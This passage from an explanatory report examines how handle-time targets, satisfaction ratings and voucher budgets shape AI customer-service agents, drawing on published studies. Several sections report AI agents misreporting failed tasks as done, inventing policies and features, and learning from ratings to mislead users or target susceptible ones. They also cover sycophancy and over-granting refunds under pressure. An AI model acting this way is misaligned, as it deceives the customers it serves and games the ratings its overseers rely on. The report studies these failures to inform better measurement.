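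In one remedy that Zhou and Ren review, the company pays the vendor for solved problems and also shares its costs. In another, which resembles a franchise, the vendor pays for each customer it receives, keeps the revenue, and bears some of the loss when customers give up waiting or don't get their problem solved. Both require an estimate of how much goodwill an unsolved problem destroys, which is hard to get from records of single conversations.

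Vendors can also charge for staff hours, which gives them little reason to hurry. *Call Center Outsourcing Contracts Under Information Asymmetry* examines contracts based on those of one large vendor, including hourly fees, per-call fees and limits on how fast staff work. Such terms can help a client that doesn't know how productive the vendor's workers are. A handle-time target may therefore be a sensible defence against padded hours, though it would be harmful in a contract that already pays per call.

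Zhou and Ren also describe a study of two-level service by Lee and colleagues, which is closer to the way companies use AI agents. "Gatekeepers" diagnose each problem, try to solve the easier ones and pass the rest to experts. A gatekeeper who attempts too much wastes time on problems that still end up with an expert, and each failed attempt also has a cost. The same is true of an AI agent that keeps trying in order to avoid a handover.

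### Time targets and human staff

De Véricourt and Zhou write that call centres commonly pay staff by the number of calls or by handle time, and that staff sometimes rush to end a call without fixing the underlying problem. They cite Read (2002) for the rushing and do not measure it themselves. From their experience at the telecoms company, where even simple problems often went unsolved, they believe that pay schemes and high staff turnover caused the low success rate. They don't establish how much of the failure came from the pay schemes.

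Transferring a call unnecessarily is tempting because it can lower average handle time. Suppose an employee transfers a call after two minutes, and a colleague then spends the usual ten minutes on it. If the centre counts each employee's part separately, average handle time falls from ten minutes to six, even though the customer spends twelve minutes on the phone. Hanging up early also lowers the average, but if the customer calls back, a colleague may have to deal with the consequences.

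A company can make these tricks less attractive by also rewarding solved problems. At the software company that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied in *Generative AI at Work*, support staff typically earned bonuses for both chats per hour and the share of chats they resolved. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical worker's pay. Staff resolved 82% of chats before the company introduced an AI assistant, so a strong incentive to work quickly did not rule out a high resolution rate.

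### Faster service without lower quality

Someone who understands a customer's problem sooner can both finish sooner and give a better answer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the best support staff often ask more questions before they diagnose the problem. This takes longer at first but makes them less likely to waste time solving the wrong problem.

The study covered 5,172 support staff, of whom 1,636 received an AI assistant at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant suggested replies and links to technical documents, which staff could edit or ignore. Its developers had trained it on past conversations, labelled by whether they came from top performers and by outcomes that included handling time and whether the problem was resolved.

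Staff resolved 15% more problems per hour. Chats were 3.7 minutes (8.5%) shorter, and staff handled more of them at once. The share of problems resolved rose by 1.3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance, and customers' survey scores barely changed. On average, staff worked faster without any measured loss of quality. Customers were also politer and asked for a supervisor less often.

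Less skilled workers gained most, with the bottom fifth resolving 36% more problems per hour. The most skilled fifth resolved no more than before, and their resolution rate and customer scores fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the suggestions may have distracted these workers or tempted them to take the quicker, easier option.

The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes a year-long experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas with 138 support staff and more than 250,000 conversations. With AI suggestions, staff replied 22% faster, and the sentiment of customers' messages improved. Staff also sent more messages, and their replies scored higher for empathy, information and solutions. These results are more about the wait between messages than about handle time, because faster replies don't necessarily make a conversation shorter.

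Customers who complained repeatedly about the same thing gained little, often because their complaints came from recurring problems with deliveries or other operations that a better message couldn't fix. Very fast replies also backfired after a failed chatbot conversation, because customers suspected they were still talking to a bot. Waiting longer before replying improved sentiment in those cases, much as delays had raised Fin's resolution counts.

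In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a larger experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, that also measured whether customers came back. The company randomly gave some of its 5,940 newer support staff an assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution. Over four weeks in early 2024, access to the assistant shortened chats by 1.1% and raised ratings by 0.04 points out of 5. It had no detectable effect on the share of customers who returned with the same problem within three days, which averaged 38%.

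The time saving was therefore probably real but small. Under the callback model, it would disappear if repeat contacts rose by 0.7 percentage points. Among the staff with the highest ratings before the experiment, repeat contacts rose and ratings fell. These employees spent more time away from each chat when they used the assistant, probably because it disrupted how they handled several customers at once.

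All three studies concern AI that assists people, so they can't show that speeding up an AI service agent would be equally safe. In the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, staff followed only 38% of suggestions on average. At Alibaba, staff with access to suggestions used one in about a fifth of their chats. An AI service agent's replies reach the customer without a person first deciding whether to use them.

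### Why the remaining calls take longer

When an AI agent takes over the easy cases, the average handle time of human staff may rise even if nobody works more slowly. Suppose a centre gets 600 easy contacts that take four minutes each and 400 hard ones that take fifteen. The average is 8.4 minutes. If an AI agent solves 500 of the easy ones, the human average rises to 12.8 minutes, although the staff's total work falls from 140 hours to about 107.

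A poor handover creates more work. If the remaining 500 customers each need two extra minutes to explain their problem again, the company loses half the staff time it had saved. De Véricourt and Zhou found that continuity can be valuable even among human staff. In one comparison, sending callers back to the employee they had spoken to before was worthwhile if that employee worked just 4% faster on each new attempt.

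A manager who keeps the old target of 8.4 minutes will now ask staff to handle fifteen-minute problems in little more than half that time. The most pressure to get off the phone will fall on customers the AI agent has already failed to help.

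## Satisfaction ratings: pleasing the customer before the result is known

Customers give satisfaction scores themselves, so a company can't raise its score just by rushing them off the phone or hiding the button for a human. But most customers give the score as soon as the conversation ends. By then they know whether the agent was polite, whether its answer made sense and how hard they had to work to get it, but often not whether it solved their problem.

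### Rating a promise

Webex's *What is CSAT?* repeats the usual advice to send the survey right after the contact, while the experience is fresh. That works well for a password reset, since the customer can log in before answering. But a customer who has just been promised £60 within ten days is asked for a rating before knowing whether the money will arrive.

Suppose 100 customers ask for refunds and the payment system fails for 20 of them. One agent tells those 20 about the failure, while another tells all 100 that the money is on its way. Suppose also that customers give a 5 if they have their refund or still expect it, a 2 if the agent admits a failure, and a 1 if a promised refund never arrives.

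| When customers rate | Agent that admits the failures | Agent that promises every refund |
|---|---|---|
| As the chat ends | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| After the refunds are due | 4.4 | 4.2 |

A company that surveys customers immediately would keep the agent that misled 20 of them.

Agents do make such false promises, at least in tests. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) searched 9,876 simulated conversations with airline, retail and telecoms customers for failed tasks that the agent described as done in its last message, such as a refund that wasn't in the company's database. The agents came from eight families of models. In airline and retail, these false claims made up nearly half of all failures and occurred in about one conversation in ten. In telecoms, there were only 15 in 4,050 conversations. This may be because the simulated telecoms customers could check whether a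 fix had worked, though Advani cautions that one such setting can't establish the cause. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are about a year old.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes an airline agent, built on a Mistral model, that invented a flight and promised a cancellation it never carried out. It presented its inventions in neat summaries with headings and checklists, which would make customers less likely to doubt them.

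People often approve of customer service conversations that failed the customer's task. In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), three annotators rated 150 simulated airline and retail conversations. Of the conversations they rated as satisfactory, 57.5% had failed the task, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so a good rating did not help predict success. Ratings of helpfulness and of whether the customer would return were no better at predicting it. One conversation that stopped in the middle of the task still got 4.6 out of 7.

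The annotators weren't waiting for their own money, so real customers may be harder to please. The sample also wasn't meant to reflect how often agents fail in practice. But *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users, found something similar. In one group of failed tasks, the simulated users were more satisfied when the agent had misreported the outcome.

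Having a language model rate the conversation instead of the customer helps only partly. Bodhwani and colleagues gave a model the task and the record of the agent's actions, and asked it to judge whether the agent had resolved the problem. Of the conversations it approved, 20% had failed, compared with 40% of all conversations. Advani got weaker results, because the judging models tended to rate a conversation as successful if it ended with a confident message. Zendesk's check on resolutions may have the same weakness.

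### Who answers the survey

Tethr's *Are customer surveys dead?* reports a 2021 study by the survey company Delighted that found average response rates of 8% for website surveys and 6% for email surveys. Level AI found that 13.3% of customers answered after a single contact but only 11.0% after a second. Tethr and Level AI both sell alternatives to surveys, so they have an interest in showing that surveys work badly.

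A low response rate does little harm if the people who answer resemble those who don't. Toronto Metropolitan University warns that ignoring differences between the two groups can bias the results. Webex says delighted and furious customers are both more likely to answer than indifferent ones, so the direction of the bias isn't obvious.

The difference that Level AI measured is too small to matter much on its own. If a fifth of a company's customers had to make a second contact, they would supply about 17% of the answers instead of 20%. A larger difference can hide a real decline. If a share *h* of customers are satisfied, and satisfied and dissatisfied customers answer at rates *r*ₛ and *r*<sub>d</sub>, the reported score is

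$$\text{score} = \frac{h\,r_s}{h\,r_s + (1-h)\,r_d}$$

Suppose 800 of a company's 1,000 customers are satisfied, and 10% of both satisfied and dissatisfied customers answer its survey. The company gets 80 good ratings and 20 bad ones, and reports 80% satisfaction. The service then gets worse, leaving only 700 customers satisfied. Some of the other 300 are so fed up that they ignore the survey, so the response rate among dissatisfied customers falls to 5%. The company now gets 70 good ratings and 15 bad ones. Its score rises to 82%, although the true figure has fallen to 70%. The only clue is the drop in responses from 100 to 85.

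### Training on ratings from before and after the outcome

Ratings can do more harm when they are used as a reward in training than when they are only reported, because training makes whatever raises them more common. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with chatbots that advised simulated shoppers. Each shopper chose among three products and had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television. The chatbot could read the full list of features, but the shopper had to ask about them.

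Liang and colleagues measured the real benefit to the shopper as

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the shopper buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the product fails the requirement} \\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price of a suitable product}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{if the product meets it} \end{cases}$$

If the two 8K televisions available cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and the more expensive one 0.77. Buying a television without 8K scores −1, which is worse than buying nothing.

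The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small models from Meta. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shoppers. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy and indicated which shop's service it preferred. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 of these comparisons to train the chatbots for each kind of advice. In one version, the shopper compared the shops right after deciding what to buy. In the other, which they call hindsight feedback, the shopper first learned whether the chosen product met the requirement.

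They tried two common training methods. PPO scores new answers as the model produces them, using a reward model that has learned from the comparisons. DPO learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons. These are the results for Llama-2-7B, with ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1:

| Training method | Feedback | Average rating | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
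| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, ratings rose during training while the real benefit fell. An average benefit of −0.71 means that at least 71% of shoppers bought something that did not meet their requirement. The chatbots had learned to claim features that the products lacked. With hindsight feedback, ratings were lower but much closer to the real benefit, which was positive.

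The explanation comes down to whose beliefs the feedback depends on. If *s* is a possible state of the world (the television has 8K, or it doesn't) and *U*(*s*) is the benefit of the shopper's choice in that state, then

$$R_{\text{immediate}} = \sum_s b(s \mid \text{chat})\,U(s), \qquad R_{\text{hindsight}} = \sum_s P(s)\,U(s)$$

Here *b* is what the shopper believes after the chat, and *P* is the probability of each state in a simulation that ignores what the chatbot said. A chatbot can raise the immediate value by making the shopper too optimistic, but it can raise the hindsight value only by leading the shopper to a better choice.

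The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. When Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself, PPO training still gave a real benefit of 0.12. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern in advice about restaurants and online courses. Training only on shopping conversations with immediate feedback also lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy at spotting made-up answers to general questions, from 57% to 50%. With hindsight feedback, it was 58%.

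They then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO, with 200 people. Each person had a shopping requirement, could ask the chatbot about features and prices, and decided whether to buy. Participants rated the service, and buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
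|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returning the product) | 64% | 23% |

The difference between the immediate ratings could easily be due to chance, so a company that A/B tested the chatbots on them would have had no reason to prefer the one that helped people more.

Participants in the study weren't spending their own money, and the chatbots' answers were written in advance. The ratings used in training came from a language model, although it agreed with the majority of human participants in all ten scenarios that Liang and colleagues checked. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has also used simulated satisfaction as a training reward. The experiment was about advice before a purchase, but a refund has the same structure, because the agent can check the payment system and the customer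 has to rely on what the agent says.

### Training on thumbs-ups and hearts

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that a model could learn to mislead people to get good ratings. They trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to give bad feedback when the model mentioned the error. The model soon learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to talk users out of booking, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong.

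In another setting, simulated users told the model about harmful urges, such as a temptation to take drugs, and only some of them rewarded encouragement. Even when just 2% did, the model learned to identify them from the information it had about them. It encouraged those users and behaved properly with everyone else. A company that checked a few hundred random conversations could easily miss this.

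Williams and colleagues also tried using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the false confirmations, but the trained model steered users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. Their results come from small models and simulated users, and all the users in the booking setting gave feedback that rewarded deception. Still, harmful behaviour increased in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

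Evidence from real users has since turned out milder. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's general chatbot partly on the predicted chance that a user would react to a message with a heart. They chose hearts because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. They then tested the versions on live users, with at least a million prompts each:

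| Weight on hearts in training | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart as they leave, so the training favoured goodbyes. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye before the user had finished. Both trained versions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the original. That would be a problem in an AI service agent, which sometimes needs to ask clarifying questions.

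About one message in a thousand gets a heart, so a 28% rise means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The helpfulness scores came from a model trained on annotators' preferences, not from the live users. Han and colleagues chose hearts because they were interested in whether users came back, but they compared the versions on hearts, so the live test doesn't establish whether more users did.

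People may also rate harmful conversations highly until they discover the harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The thumbs-up rate was above average for conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, but below average where there were signs that a user's values or actions had actually been distorted. These are correlations from a general assistant, but they fit the fall between the first and second ratings in the shopping study.

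### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to please people at the expense of accuracy "sycophancy".

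The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company didn't determine how much of the problem came from the ratings.

Ratings also influenced the decision to launch. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the users' reaction. It later described this as the wrong call. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

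People ask ChatGPT, a general assistant, about their ideas, relationships and feelings, which leaves far more room for flattery than a question about a payment does. An AI service agent is more likely to please customers by agreeing with their explanation of the problem. If the customer with the double charge suggests that it's probably a temporary hold, the agent can please them by agreeing without checking.

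Companies may encourage sycophancy by asking for a friendly manner. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be warm could make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Researchers still disagree about what causes sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or both are responsible.

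### False claims that save the company money

Agents can also mislead customers without being trained on ratings. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models in eight kinds of customer service, including refunds and billing disputes. Each model first answered a neutral question to confirm that it knew what the company owed the customer. It then served a simulated customer under private instructions that favoured a cheaper outcome for the company but never told it to lie.

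The models made false claims in about a quarter of these cases on average. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did in more than half. The false claims often involved an invented policy. With the 11 models that made false claims most often, customers who began with little trust in the agent caught 72% of them, while those who began with high trust caught 32%. The agents made false claims to both groups at about the same rate, so they showed no sign of targeting trusting customers the way Williams and colleagues' model had learned to.

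The choice of model seems to matter a great deal. In small experiments, further training on honest examples reduced the false claims, and training that favoured the company's interests didn't significantly increase them. But an immediate rating is a poor safeguard against them, because a customer who believes an invented policy will probably blame the policy and not the agent.

### What ratings are good for

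An agent might accuse the customer of lying before refunding the £60. Its resolution rate, containment and handle time would look fine, and only the rating would reveal the insult. Ratings can also reveal confusing answers, which closure counts miss because a case can be counted as closed when the customer gives up. Even after withdrawing its update, OpenAI said that user feedback was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

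Ratings are also related to whether people come back. In Han and colleagues' data, a rise of ten percentage points in a new user's thumbs-down rate went with 7% lower odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. For someone with a 50% chance of staying, that would mean a chance of about 48%. Part of this link may reflect that people who like chatbots rate them well and keep using them. Evidence on purchases is more mixed. In the restaurant study by Norvell and colleagues, return visits followed a different pattern from satisfaction.

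The simplest improvement is to ask customers again once they can know the result. For a refund, that means the day after the money is due. In the shopping study, asking later revealed a large difference between two chatbots that had seemed equally good. Fewer customers may answer a later survey, though, and some will blame the agent for a slow bank. A company can avoid both problems by checking its payment records for missing refunds, and it can also count repeat contacts. Statistical methods can help with outcomes that take months to appear.

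Asking for the rating later doesn't help if the customer never finds out that the agent was wrong. Suppose the extra charge also caused a £15 overdraft fee, and the agent wrongly says that the shop never repays those. The customer may believe this, give the same rating a month later and never raise the fee again. To find the mistake, the shop has to compare the agent's answer with its refund policy.

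## Refunds and vouchers as a quick way to end a complaint

A customer who accepts a voucher usually stops complaining, so offering one can improve the resolution rate, handle time and satisfaction score even if the agent never found out what went wrong. The voucher may also be worth much less than the customer lost, or go to someone the company owed nothing.

Suppose a bug in the shop's checkout caused the £60 double charge. One agent apologises and immediately offers a £10 voucher. If the customer accepts, the conversation ends in two minutes with a good rating, but the customer has still lost £50. Another agent refunds the £60 and adds the £10 voucher. This customer has lost nothing, but could be double-charged again on the next order if nobody tells the shop's engineers about the bug.

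Suppose the bug affects 200 customers a month and would cost £5,000 to fix. The £10 vouchers cost the shop £2,000 a month, so the repair would pay for itself in two and a half months. The vouchers would still look better on the metrics, because they would add 200 quick, well-rated resolutions a month, which the shop would lose if it fixed the bug.

Refusing to offer goodwill isn't a good solution either. A customer who has lost an afternoon to the company's mistake may reasonably expect more than a refund. Uber's $5 coupons after late rides slightly raised later spending, even after subtracting the discounts. The agent has to find out enough about the complaint to choose a suitable amount.

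### Testing agents on complaints

Ng and colleagues built ServiceBench, a test of how AI agents handle complaints. Its 2,500 scenarios involve airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride and delivery services, and each started as a real complaint to a company's account on X. Those exchanges were too short for a full test, so the team generated a more detailed story and a company record for each one, then edited them by hand.

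In the main tests, GPT-5 plays the customer, who knows the whole story but reveals it gradually in messages of up to 50 words. The agent starts with only a summary of the complaint and the company's record. It can offer a refund of the price, compensation for losses the failure caused, and up to $200 in goodwill. It is instructed to use the smallest remedy that deals with the problem. When the customer accepts the outcome or gives up, GPT-5 scores the conversation from 1 to 5 on distributive, procedural and interactional justice, and the three scores are averaged.

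These are the results for five of the seven models, averaged over the five industries:

| Agent's model | Justice score | Average goodwill offered | Customers who accepted the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.65 | $41 | 89% |
| GPT-5 | 3.58 | $48 | 96% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.10 | $58 | 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.54 | $13 | 76% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.43 | $39 | 57% |

Qwen3-32B treated customers less fairly than DeepSeek-V4-Pro and gave away about 40% more, but a company that counted only accepted outcomes would rate the two equally.

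Llama 3.3 70B had the opposite problem. It offered an average of about $12 for both the least and the most serious complaints, while Qwen3-32B's average rose from $50 to $70. Three-quarters of Llama's customers accepted the outcome anyway. An agent that pays too little can therefore look cheap and fairly successful unless someone checks whether its offers match the harm.

Agents did relatively well on disputed charges, where the remedy is usually clear, and worst on lost-baggage cases that needed follow-up and other problems that required investigation. A voucher is especially tempting in those cases because it can end the conversation before the investigation starts.

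### Paying before asking

Qwen3-32B made its first goodwill offer in its first reply in 92% of cases, when the customer had revealed only about 19% of the relevant facts. GPT-4o mini did so in 63% of cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had the best justice score, was slower, making its first offer in its first reply in 31% of cases and in its second in 48%. Even so, customers had revealed only 26% of the facts on average when it made that offer.

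In one case, a hotel guest had to change rooms at 1 a.m. because nobody could turn off the shower. In its first reply, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave her a $169 refund and $100 in goodwill, then asked how the problem had affected her plans. She said she had started an important hike exhausted and still didn't understand why maintenance couldn't stop the shower. The agent addressed neither point, and instead told her when to expect the money and said it looked forward to her next stay. The guest thanked it but said she would have liked more explanation. This would count as a success on most per-interaction metrics, although the agent never found out what was wrong with the shower.

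An early offer can also turn a complaint into haggling. Another customer had paid $399 for an airport lounge membership that didn't work on her trip. Qwen3-32B offered $50, then $200, then $300, which was over its limit, and then went back down to $200. She left to dispute the payment with her card company. The agent had already conceded that the airline hadn't made the membership's limits clear, but it never properly assessed whether that entitled her to a refund.

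Ng and colleagues also ran a version of the test in which agents got the customer's full story at the start. Scores for all three kinds of justice improved, so the agents' weakness was in getting the facts. The agents also offered moderately more goodwill, which suggests that they had underpaid some customers whose problems they hadn't understood. A company that looks only at how much it pays out could therefore prefer an agent that doesn't ask customers about their problems.

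More questions aren't always better. When a customer complained that a hotel booking had vanished, GPT-5 offered $30 and then kept asking for details, such as the room type and how many times the customer had clicked "Pay now", even though the customer had already explained the problem and repeatedly asked for a clear answer. Some of the details might have helped an engineer, but the agent could have asked for them all at once.

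The customer's manner can also affect the outcome. Agents sometimes gave in too readily to aggressive customers and often failed to take the initiative with passive ones. If real agents do the same, a company could pay too much to customers who shout and too little to those who quietly accept the first offer.

### Procedures and training

Ng and colleagues gave four models written procedures like those that companies give their human staff, and all four did better. GPT-5's justice score rose from 3.45 to 3.92, while its average goodwill fell slightly, from $54 to $53. Llama 3.3 70B's score rose from 2.41 to 2.84, and its goodwill rose from $11 to $20, which probably corrected some of its underpayment. Examples of past cases helped less. Giving the models both removed most of the benefit, perhaps because the models had trouble reconciling the two.

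Training can also help. The team trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 5,125 good replies and then on 1,018 pairs of better and worse ones. They chose the pairs to target weaknesses found in the earlier tests.

| Qwen3-8B | Justice score | Average goodwill | Customers who accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.95 | $86 | 79% |
| After training on good replies | 3.47 | $51 | 91% |
| After training on pairs as well | 3.58 | $45 | 96% |

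The final version scored higher than GPT-5, which got 3.44 on the same test. It also nearly halved the amount given as goodwill, so fairer treatment doesn't have to cost more. For the subscription customer described earlier, each point of retention is worth about $3.33, so retention would have to fall by more than 12 points to erase the saving of roughly $42 per complaint. This saving counts vouchers at face value, though they usually cost the company less. Fairer treatment might well raise retention, but ServiceBench can't test this because it doesn't follow customers after the conversation.

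Some of the improvement may also come from the model learning to fit the judge's scoring criteria. The team used justice scores to help select good replies for training, and a model then graded the result on the same criteria. In a separate check of 200 conversations, GPT-5's scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.8 for each kind of justice. This supports the scoring in general, but for a model trained on high-scoring replies, the scores could still overstate the improvement.

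The dollar amounts are less reliable than the ranking of the models. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro played the customers instead of GPT-5, GPT-5's average goodwill as an agent fell from $53 to $36, although its justice score barely changed. People with experience in service work rated the realism of the simulated customers 4.1 out of 5 on average. But no human staff took the test, so it can't show whether people would make fewer premature offers. Most of the models date from 2025 or earlier.

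### A voucher budget for food delivery

A company can also include the cost of vouchers in the training reward. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this at Meituan with agents that handle complaints about food deliveries. The agents practised on simulated customers modelled on real business data. They could issue one voucher per conversation but couldn't give refunds. They were also instructed to pose as human.

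Leaving out a step that rescales the numbers, the reward for the agent's message at turn *t* of conversation *i* is

$$r_{i,t} = S_i + P_{i,t} - \lambda v_{i,t}$$

Here *S* is the simulated customer's satisfaction at the end of the conversation, and *P* is another language model's score for the agent's conduct in that turn. The variable *v* is 1 if the agent issues a voucher in that turn and 0 otherwise, and *λ* is the penalty for issuing one. The conduct score penalizes the early offers seen in ServiceBench by deducting marks when an agent offers a voucher before it has enough information.

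The penalty changes during training to keep vouchers close to a budget of 30% of conversations. In simplified form, the update is

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda + K(\text{voucher rate} - 0.30)\big)$$

where *K* sets how quickly the penalty reacts. If 40% of a batch of conversations include a voucher, the penalty rises and the agent learns to issue fewer. If only 20% do, the penalty falls. The full version also takes into account past overspending and how quickly the rate is changing, so that the penalty doesn't swing too far in either direction.

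Gao and colleagues then tested the agents on 80 simulated customers, three times each. In the harder setting, more customers were uncooperative, and most of them insisted on a full refund:

| Model | Satisfaction, out of 5 | Conversations with a voucher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.91 | 70.0% |
| LongCat-Flash | 2.18 | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained for this job | 1.88 | 37.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained on examples | 2.15 | 45.0% |
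| Qwen2.5-14B, trained with the full reward | 3.05 | 27.5% |

LongCat-Flash gave almost everyone a voucher and still left customers unhappy, presumably because so many of them wanted their money back. The trained model satisfied customers more with far fewer vouchers. The comparison somewhat favors the trained model, because the larger models weren't trained for the task and their instructions mentioned cost control but no 30% limit. But a different model simulated the customers in the test than in training, so the trained model can't have learned only the quirks of one simulator.

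For the smaller 7B model, the team compared several ways of handling the cost:

| Voucher penalty for the 7B model | Satisfaction, out of 5 | Conversations with a voucher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.60 | 38.8% |
| Fixed | 2.52 | 24.6% |
| Adjusts to the budget | 2.74 | 30.8% |

The fixed penalty cut vouchers the most but also produced the lowest satisfaction. The adjusting penalty produced higher satisfaction but went slightly over budget, and the voucher rate reached 34.6% in the easier setting. The effect on voucher rates is clearer than the differences in satisfaction, which could be partly due to chance with only 80 customers.

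The budget of 30 vouchers per 100 customers protects the company's money, but it isn't based on how many customers deserve one. If 40 do, the agent must turn away at least 10 of them to stay within the budget. If only 20 do, it can give 10 vouchers to people who don't deserve them. The budget also limits only the number of vouchers, not their value, so the agent could meet it with large vouchers or tiny ones.

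The conduct score might help vouchers reach the right people, but it has its own bias towards the company. An agent gets no marks for scenario rules if it admits fault without conclusive evidence. This protects the company from false claims, but it could also teach the agent to be evasive when a customer is right but has no photo to prove it.

The reward also ends with the conversation, so it is the same whether the customer orders every week afterwards or never again.

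One of the sample conversations also shows how a model judge can miss a serious mistake. A customer refused to send photos of a bad meal and demanded a refund. The trained 7B agent eventually promised to start the refund process immediately, although it had no way to give refunds. The scoring rules count refund promises as failures, but the judge still gave the conversation 12 out of 12 for logic. Gao and colleagues present it as a success, although the simulated customer gave it 2 out of 5.

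### When past refunds earned good ratings

An agent with a memory can become too generous without further training. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) describes 40 test cases set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a record of three past successes and three failures, followed by a new request. In customer service, a success meant a satisfaction score of at least 90. The agent also saw how often each action had succeeded. If refunds had usually earned high scores, the agent might refund a customer who had only asked about the exchange policy.

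None of the seven models made this kind of mistake without the memory. With it, they made the mistake in about 72% of cases on average, choosing what had worked before even though it went against the customer's or the company's interests. GPT-5 did so least often.

That figure covers all four fields, so the rate for customer service alone could be quite different. The team also wrote the records themselves, so the result shows how strongly a misleading memory can influence an agent, but not how often an agent's memory becomes misleading.

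A second experiment let the memory build up by itself. Qwen2.5-72B served simulated customers for 100 rounds, and after every ten rounds the team tested it on ten requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse, so a check at round 50 would have missed the problem. Shortly before the decline, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then started to treat refunds as a reliable way to please customers. This was one run with one model, but it shows that a single rating can change what an agent does.

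Shao and colleagues told the models to treat their memories as reference material and to decide each case independently, which reduced the average rate of bad choices from 71.8% to 51.4%. A better safeguard might be to record why each refund was justified along with the customer's rating, so that the agent has something other than the rating to copy.

### Discounts under friendly pressure

Agents can give away too much even when nobody scores them on satisfaction. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. A blog post by the programmer Simon Willison, also called *Project Vend*, quotes Claudius's instructions to "generate profits".

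In the first phase, staff talked Claudius into giving them many discount codes and some free items, including a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it resumed within days. The shop lost money. Anthropic suggested that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it much too willing to agree to requests.

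For the second phase, the company used newer models, gave Claudius better tools, and added a second Claude agent as chief executive, partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, even though both meant giving up all the revenue from a sale. The chief executive approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. A company that sets a budget for vouchers could see the same shift if its agent can also give refunds.

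The shop was an unusual test because the staff were trying to trick the agent for fun, and most of them were asking for bargains, not complaining about a fault. Ordinary customers would probably push less hard, although some would quickly learn to push harder if it worked. The experiment also can't show whether training on satisfaction scores makes an agent more generous, because Anthropic didn't train Claudius for the job. But it suggests that some models are too accommodating even before a company starts rewarding them for high ratings.

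The shop's finances improved in the second phase, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of the chief executive. One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. This made the quotes more realistic, though customers often had to pay more and wait longer.

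## What published deployments show

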